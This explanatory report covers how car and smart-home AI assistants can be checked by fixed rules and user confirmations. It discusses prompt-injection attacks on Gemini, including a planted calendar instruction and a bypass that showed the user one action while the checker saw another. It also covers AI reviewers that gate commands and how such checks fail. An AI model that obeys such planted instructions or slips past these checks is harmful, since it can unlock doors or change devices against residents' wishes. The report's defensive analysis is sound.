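The test was easier than real use in one respect, because every scenario gave the models a correct transcript and correct information about the speaker. A real car would have to work these out from a noisy cabin. Afroze and colleagues set the right answers themselves, without independent judges, and counted every wrong execution equally, however harmful. The test included none of the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

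Small error rates still matter at the scale of a carmaker or an assistant company. If an assistant let through 2 of every 161 requests that it should not carry out at once, it would let through about 1,240 in every 100,000. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the scenarios don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. With only two errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 4,400 per 100,000.

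### Why the model should not have the last word

Independent enforcement means that separate software, which the language model cannot override, checks permissions and device state. Afroze and colleagues conclude that cars need it, though they didn't build or test such a system. Lynk & Co's fix after the headlight crash was a rule of this kind.

Models make mistakes, and outsiders can cause more of them. A stronger model reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Even a perfect score on these 161 scenarios would be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 2%. A much larger test could rule out an error rate that high for ordinary requests, but an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version works.

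Some of these mistakes, such as unlocking a door at night, can do harm before anyone can reverse them. The argument therefore supports a fixed check for only a small set of an assistant's actions.

People can inspect a fixed rule far more thoroughly than they can inspect a language model. Afroze's scenarios vary the speaker's role (four options), whether the speaker is authenticated, whether the command may be a recording, and the vehicle's state (about six kinds). That makes about 4 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 96 combinations for each action. An engineer can print every combination for unlocking the doors, ask a colleague to read them, and test them all before the car goes on sale.

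A rule can't independently check a language model if it relies on information the model supplies. If the model fills in the field that records whether the car is parked, and gets it wrong, the rule will use the wrong value. The speed must come from the car's own sensors, and the record of a user's confirmation must come from the software that received the answer.

Each rule should be enforced where the information it depends on is available. A rule about speed should be enforced in the car, which has the speed reading. There, it also stops an intruder who has taken over the owner's account. A rule about what the babysitter may do has to be enforced by a company that holds the household's accounts, because the lock receives nothing that identifies her.

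### A model that proposes and a checker that approves

AgentGuardUtil, the system that Bouchekir and colleagues entered in the CAR-bench competition, separates proposing an action from approving it.

At the start of a conversation, the system translates the carmaker's written policy into rules that software can run. One policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, one rear window is closed and the other is 10% open. If the language model proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, a checker sends the proposal back with the two missing commands to close the front windows. The checker also works out what state the car would be in after the proposed commands, so it can flag a proposal that would break a rule.

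Another 25 fixed checks test, for example, whether the model read the car's state before proposing a command that depends on it. Findings that are certain always send the draft back. Another language model can confirm or dismiss those that are only suspicions.

In a single try, AgentGuardUtil beat the organisers' plain system by less than seven percentage points and processed more than four times as much text. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many dangerous actions a checker would stop.

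Several of its design choices suit a competition better than control of a door lock. A language model writes the rules, and no check applies where it fails to write one. If a check crashes, the system ignores it so that a faulty check cannot block a good reply. The number of revisions is limited. If certain problems remain after the last one, the model gets one more attempt, which the system releases without another check. A system that controls a lock or garage door should instead refuse a command whenever a check fails or cannot run.

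### Objections to fixed rules

A fixed rule can block an action when someone needs it. A rule against unlocking by voice while the car is moving would also block unlocking after a crash that left the speed sensor stuck at 60. This matters little if the inside door handle still works, because the rule limits only the assistant. It matters much more for someone who relies on voice because a disability keeps them from reaching the handle or switch. Leaving the action to manual control denies it to that person, so the maker should offer another route, such as a phone or a switch mounted on a wheelchair.

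Fixed rules also ignore context. When He and colleagues asked whether it should matter who else is nearby, some participants said they would allow more while they were at home because they could supervise, and others said they would allow less because people could ask them instead. No single rule suits both groups, so each household has to choose.

A rule can, however, set an outer limit and leave judgement within it to the model. *CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for software that defends cars against cyberattacks. An action runs only if fixed rules allow it and a separate language model agrees that it serves the stated purpose, so the model cannot permit an action that the rules forbid. The paper's tests measured how well the system finds software flaws, not how well this guard works. The arrangement would also miss some harm, since a false message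 can slow a car dangerously without breaking any limit on speed.

The strongest objection is that there would be too many rules. The 22 actions and six kinds of people in He's study make 132 permissions. The study also asked about eight circumstances, such as the time of day and the user's location. If each of these were a yes or no, there would be 256 combinations for every permission, or more than 33,000 in all. No family will set that many. Rules can also contradict each other. AgentGuardUtil needed a mechanism to stop two checks from sending a draft back and forth until no revisions were left.

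Makers can leave owners fewer rules to set by reserving fixed rules for actions that do serious harm before anyone can reverse them, and by supplying most of those rules with the device. Speed limits on unlocking a car and a minimum temperature for a boiler need no decision from the owner. The household then has to decide only who may open the doors, disarm the alarm and add new users, and defaults like He's would make most of those choices for a family that never opens the settings.

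## What a confirmation can and cannot establish

A household's rules can permit an action that nobody in the house wants at that moment. If Ruth asks the assistant to turn off the hall light and it prepares to unlock the front door instead, no rule stops it, because she is allowed to unlock that door at any hour. Only Ruth can catch the mistake, and only if the assistant tells her what it is about to do.

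A confirmation, the further sign that the assistant asks for before the device moves, gives her that chance.

A confirmation does not authenticate the speaker, since a recording can supply the "yes". Nor does it authorize the action. If a driver at motorway speed asks to unlock the doors and says "yes" when the car asks her to confirm, her wishes are clear, but the car should still refuse.

A confirmation can expose a gap between what the assistant is about to do and what the user wants, whether the gap comes from a misunderstanding or from an instruction that somebody planted in an email. The check works only if the person answering is honest and paying attention. Someone who intends harm, such as a man turning down the heating to punish his wife, will confirm the action.

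### Five conditions

A confirmation is useful to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. It names the action and the device.
2. It comes from someone entitled to have the action done.
3. It travels by a second channel, meaning a different route from the request, which the attacker does not control.
4. It covers one action only.
5. The assistant asks seldom enough that people still read or listen to the question.

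Google gives device makers two example confirmations that name what the device will do. In the simpler one, a user asks to dim the living room light, and Assistant says it is dimming the light and asks if she is sure. In the fuller one, she asks to switch the air conditioner to heat. The maker's server replies with the target temperature for heating, and Assistant asks whether she wants 28 degrees. The temperature comes from the server, so she learns something about the result that was not in her request.

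The software should build the confirmation question from the command it is about to send. If the language model writes the question itself, a model that has followed a planted instruction may also describe the action misleadingly.

Whether a confirmation counts as a second channel depends on the attacker. A prompt on Ruth's phone blocks commands from a television, a laser or a stranger at the letterbox, because none of them can touch the phone. It does nothing against an intruder who has taken over her account and receives its alerts on his own phone, as the researchers who broke into two carmakers' login systems could. When Ruth types her request in a chat on the phone, the request and the prompt appear on the same screen. A confirmation box that the phone's own software draws outside the chat still helps, because text in the chat cannot press its buttons.

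The calendar attack on Gemini, in which a "thanks" set off a planted action, shows why an approval should cover one action and be tied to one command. The request for approval should expire if the user doesn't answer promptly.

Alexa is less strict with alarms. If someone tries to arm the alarm while a window is open, the alarm company can have Alexa offer to arm it anyway, but the only option Amazon provides is to ignore every open sensor at once. Unless Alexa lists them all, someone who knows only about an open bathroom window may say yes and leave an open patio door unguarded too.

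One confirmation can safely cover several actions if the user sees all of them first. In an example from Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a user asks Gemini to delete everything on a Saturday, and Gemini shows her the three events before asking her to confirm. Her approval then covers only those three events.

### Five ways of asking

The table tests five common methods against the conditions. The ratings are judgements and assume a competent maker.

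| Method | Names action and device | From someone entitled | Second channel | One action only | Seldom enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken yes | If the assistant reads the command back | No | No | If the software discards the answer afterwards | At risk, because asking is so easy |
| Spoken PIN | Often not | From anyone who knows the code | No | Yes, but the code works again next time | Usually, because it is a nuisance |
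| Phone prompt with fingerprint | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker holds the account | Yes | Only if the maker limits it |
| Button on the device | Device yes, action not always | From anyone who can reach it | Yes, against anyone who isn't there | Yes | Yes, because of the walk |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | If the notice does | Nobody has to answer | If the notice goes to a phone | Yes | At risk, since people stop reading notices |

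A spoken yes protects against honest mistakes and almost nothing else, because it can come from any voice the microphone picks up, including a child in the back seat or an actor on the radio.

A spoken PIN keeps out people who don't know it, but anyone who overhears it can use it to pass as the owner. It is also poor at catching misunderstandings. In Google's example, Assistant responds to an unlock request with "Can I have your security code?", which names neither the door nor the action. A user who had asked about a lamp would realize from the question that something was wrong, but one who had asked for the front door would give the code and open the garage if Assistant had picked that instead.

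The phone prompt works best. The screen has room to show the action and the device, the fingerprint ties the answer to a person, and sound in the kitchen can't trigger an approval. However, the user needs a charged phone within reach, and her fingerprint isn't evidence that she read the screen.

Requiring a button press on the device suits rare and serious changes, such as adding a new user to a lock or resetting it. Few people would mind walking to the door for that once a year, and a remote attacker can't press the button. A button on the lock makes no sense for everyday unlocking, because anyone standing there could turn the lock by hand.

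A delay with a chance to cancel isn't strictly a confirmation, because it treats silence as consent. It works well when harm builds up slowly. If the assistant is about to turn off the boiler for a fortnight, it can send a message and wait ten minutes, and the house will hardly cool. A delay is nearly useless for a front door, because a burglar can wait it out, while a resident carrying shopping needs to get in immediately. Alarms already have a delay of this kind. According to Amazon, an alarm company can set a pause of up to 255 seconds before the system arms. The pause is meant to let people leave, but it also gives anyone still in the house time to object.

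### What Google and Amazon require of device makers

Google requires a PIN for doors, garages, alarms and cameras. For nearly everything else, it lets device makers choose whether to ask users a yes-or-no question before carrying out a command. The question is available for setting temperatures, switching things on and off, and devices that fill with water, such as baths. A maker of electric heaters can therefore choose whether to require confirmation before a heater turns on.

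Google also gives device makers a standard response for too many wrong guesses, which sends the user to the device's own app, but it doesn't specify how many failed attempts must trigger that response. The August lock was vulnerable in the laser experiments because it allowed unlimited guesses.

The Gemini phone app leaves PIN-protected actions, such as unlocking a door, to the Google Home app, even when the owner makes the request. It can still turn on a heater in an empty room, although Google tells users not to rely on it for requests that could cause "injury or harm if they fail to start or stop". Google's statement on the calendar attack suggests that Gemini may require confirmation first, but doesn't list the devices this applies to.

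Amazon's rules differ by product. Home locks need the opt-in and spoken PIN that Schlage describes. Ring, Amazon's security brand, follows the same pattern for its Access Controller Pro, which opens a door after a voice command and a code.

The owner of an alarm must opt in to disarming it by voice. If she creates a new code for this, Alexa stores it and sends the order to the alarm company only if the spoken code matches. She can instead use the codes she already types into the alarm, if the company supports this, and the company then checks them. When the alarm is set for an empty house, nobody can switch it to the night setting without first disarming it, which takes the code.

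Cars have the strictest rules. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, last updated in July 2026, requires a PIN or password before an add-on may unlock a car or disarm its alarm. This can be either a PIN of at least four digits that the carmaker manages, or a personal PIN or one-time password combined with a voice that Alexa recognises. After three wrong attempts in a row, the old PIN stops working and the owner has to choose a new one. The add-on should also remind the owner to change the PIN every 60 days.

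These rules would have removed two weaknesses that the laser researchers found: an add-on that didn't require a PIN to open a Tesla, and Ford's unlimited PIN guesses. The 60-day reminder is less useful, since a thief who overhears a code will probably use it within days. Amazon also lets carmakers offer an opt-out to owners who have set a PIN, but doesn't explain what protects the car once they opt out.

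The one-time password deserves wider use. The owner has to register a mobile number for it, so the code presumably reaches her phone, and she then speaks it to Alexa. A neighbour who overhears the code can't reuse it. An attacker would need her phone, or a way to make it read messages aloud, to learn the code in time. Amazon requires less to unlock a front door, where one four-digit code can stay in use for years, although a burglar with time in an empty house can do at least as much damage as a car thief.

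### Confirmations inside Gemini

Google began adding confirmations to Gemini before the calendar attack became public in August 2025. That June, it described a system that asks the user about potentially risky operations, giving the deletion of calendar events as an example. Its later statement, published by Nassi and colleagues, describes a broader rule under which Gemini needs explicit approval for potentially risky operations that involve a user's documents and email, cross from one application to another, or control devices. Google says these protections reached all users before the disclosure.

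The software that decides when to ask for confirmation matters as much as the question. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation among the deterministic defences, which follow fixed rules. A central policy engine governs these defences, and Google can change its settings quickly without retraining a model. An instruction hidden in an email might mislead a language model into skipping confirmation, but it can't change a fixed rule that requires it.

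A language model is less dependable than a fixed policy at choosing when to ask for confirmation. In the car tests by Afroze and colleagues, 20 scenarios called for one. The smallest model chose to confirm in none of them, the larger Llama in nine, GPT-4o in 16, and the two Gemini models in 19 each. A policy that lists "unlock all doors, passenger, parked" will get that case right every time.

Fixed rules determine whether Gemini asks for confirmation, but they don't guarantee that the user understands what she is approving. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company SafeBreach got past Google's newer defences by separating what the user hears from what Gemini's security check sees, a weakness Google has since mitigated. The user's answer could therefore approve a different action from the one she had in mind. A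 record that she said yes is weak evidence that she approved the action unless the same software can also show which question she heard.

### Approving without reading

The best recent evidence on how people answer confirmation prompts comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before each command that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

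Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. So Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers to work on programming tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

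An automatic reviewer, a separate AI program that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that people had approved. People rejected six that the reviewer had allowed.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working in a practice environment, where a disaster would not have hurt them. Ruth has more at stake at her own front door, and "unlock the front door" is far easier to understand than a line of computer code, so household prompts will probably do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than a person cooking dinner. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to homes, because it comes from comparing testers who did the same job and differed mainly in how many prompts they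 had already answered.

The same users were much more critical when Claude Code asked them to approve plans, rejecting 39% of them. Some of those rejections surely came from programmers who wanted the work done another way, but users who reject that many plans must be looking at them. Plans arrive rarely, and each describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language. A household equivalent would be one message at bedtime that lists the door, the alarm and the heating, instead of three separate questions.

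People who tire of prompts also try to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. If frequent prompts annoy a household enough that it disables them, less frequent prompts that stay on would protect it better.

Frequent prompts help attackers as well. An attacker who can trigger a request can repeat it until a resident approves it to make the phone stop buzzing. If she approves one false prompt in 20 without thinking, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. A limit of three unanswered requests would cut that to 14%.

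When a user approves a prompt without reading it, the system still records that the user approved the action. The prompt can shift blame for an accident to the user more reliably than it prevents one. Regulators and courts should give little weight to a logged "yes" from a system that prompts the user forty times a day.

### Forty commands a day

Suppose a household gives its assistant 40 commands a day, two of them hazardous, such as unlocking the front door and turning off the heating. The assistant gets one command in 10,000 wrong and is equally likely to get any command wrong.

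| | Confirm everything | Confirm the two hazardous commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in a year | 14,600 | 730 |
| Errors that a perfectly attentive user would catch | 1.46 | 0.073 |
| Hazardous errors among them | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Time spent, at four seconds a prompt | About 16 hours | About 49 minutes |

Confirming every command catches at most 1.5 errors a year, nearly all of them trivial, such as the wrong lamp. The extra 13,870 prompts catch no additional hazardous errors and may cause the household to miss some. If attention fell from 17% to 5%, as it did among the programmers, a household that confirms everything would catch fewer than a third as many hazardous errors as one that confirms two commands. The drop might be smaller because household prompts are spread over a day rather than packed into a session.

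The system must decide whether to ask for confirmation based on the command it is about to send, not on what the user asked for. If Ruth asks for a lamp and the assistant prepares to unlock the door, a system that checks only her request would unlock it without asking. Such errors are so rare that catching them adds almost nothing to the 730.

A maker with a million such households would see 73,000 hazardous errors a year, or 200 a day, even though a single family may consider one every 14 years too rare to bother with. The calculation covers only honest mistakes. An attacker will concentrate on the commands that can do harm, which are the ones this household confirms.

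### Prompts at the wheel

A driver has less attention to spare than someone at home. A phone prompt is the worst way to ask her for confirmation, because she would have to find the phone, read it and touch it. If that took five seconds, a car at 100 km/h would travel about 140 metres. A spoken question lets her keep her eyes on the road, but it still distracts her when she is already busy enough to have asked for help.

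This objection is much stronger against confirming everything in a car than against confirming a few things. Most requests made while driving concern temperature, music and navigation, where the car can act at once and the driver can correct it. The most dangerous requests don't need a question either, because at speed the car should usually refuse them or leave the driver to use the controls. An interlock can keep the headlights on without any question to the driver. People mostly want to unlock the car, the action Amazon's rules single out, when they have stopped.

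Confirmation remains awkward in a few cases. A driver turning into her street might ask the car to open the garage at home. That command is hazardous for the house, and she is giving it while steering. Asking her to recite a PIN in traffic is a poor solution. Google lets device makers skip the code when a key fob is close to the door, and a garage could do the same when it detects the owner's car or key in the driveway. A thief who stole the car could then open the garage too, as he could with an ordinary remote control clipped to the sun visor. When sensors can't settle whether to allow a request, the car can hold it until the car stops.

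### People who rely on voice

Voice control is most valuable to people who can't easily reach a lock, hold a phone or press a small button. A woman who uses a wheelchair and has little movement in her hands may depend on it to let her carer in each morning. If the lock accepts only a button press or a fingerprint as confirmation, she can no longer do this, while a neighbour without her disability loses only a few seconds.

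This has already happened with some products. Nuki customers can no longer lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, although locking is the safe action and Google's rules don't require a PIN for it. When ElPell asked in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* why Gemini on a Pixel Watch would not open a garage door, a Google community specialist suggested using the Google Home app by hand or switching back to the older Google Assistant. Somebody who can't handle a phone can't use the app, and switching back won't last on home devices, where Google is retiring the older assistant.

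A system should specify what a confirmation has to establish and let people choose how to give it. None of the five conditions requires the use of hands. The phone can read a one-time code into the owner's earphone, and speaking the code identifies her as the person with the phone. A large switch on a wheelchair, or one that she operates with her head or breath, gives the same security as a button. Somebody whose speech is hard for software to recognise may be unable to use a spoken PIN but can easily press a switch, and a blind user needs the prompt read aloud before she can approve it.

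An adult should be able to accept more risk at her own door. If she might fall and need to let a paramedic in, a lock that rejects her voice may be more dangerous to her than a burglar. The maker can limit the added risk, for instance by accepting a simple spoken code only during the hour when the carer usually arrives, and by sending a message each time the door opens.

Letting a relative or carer confirm commands on a resident's behalf is convenient, and device makers will be tempted to offer it first. But it also gives that person control over who comes into her home. She needs to be able to cancel the arrangement by voice, without the other person's help or phone.
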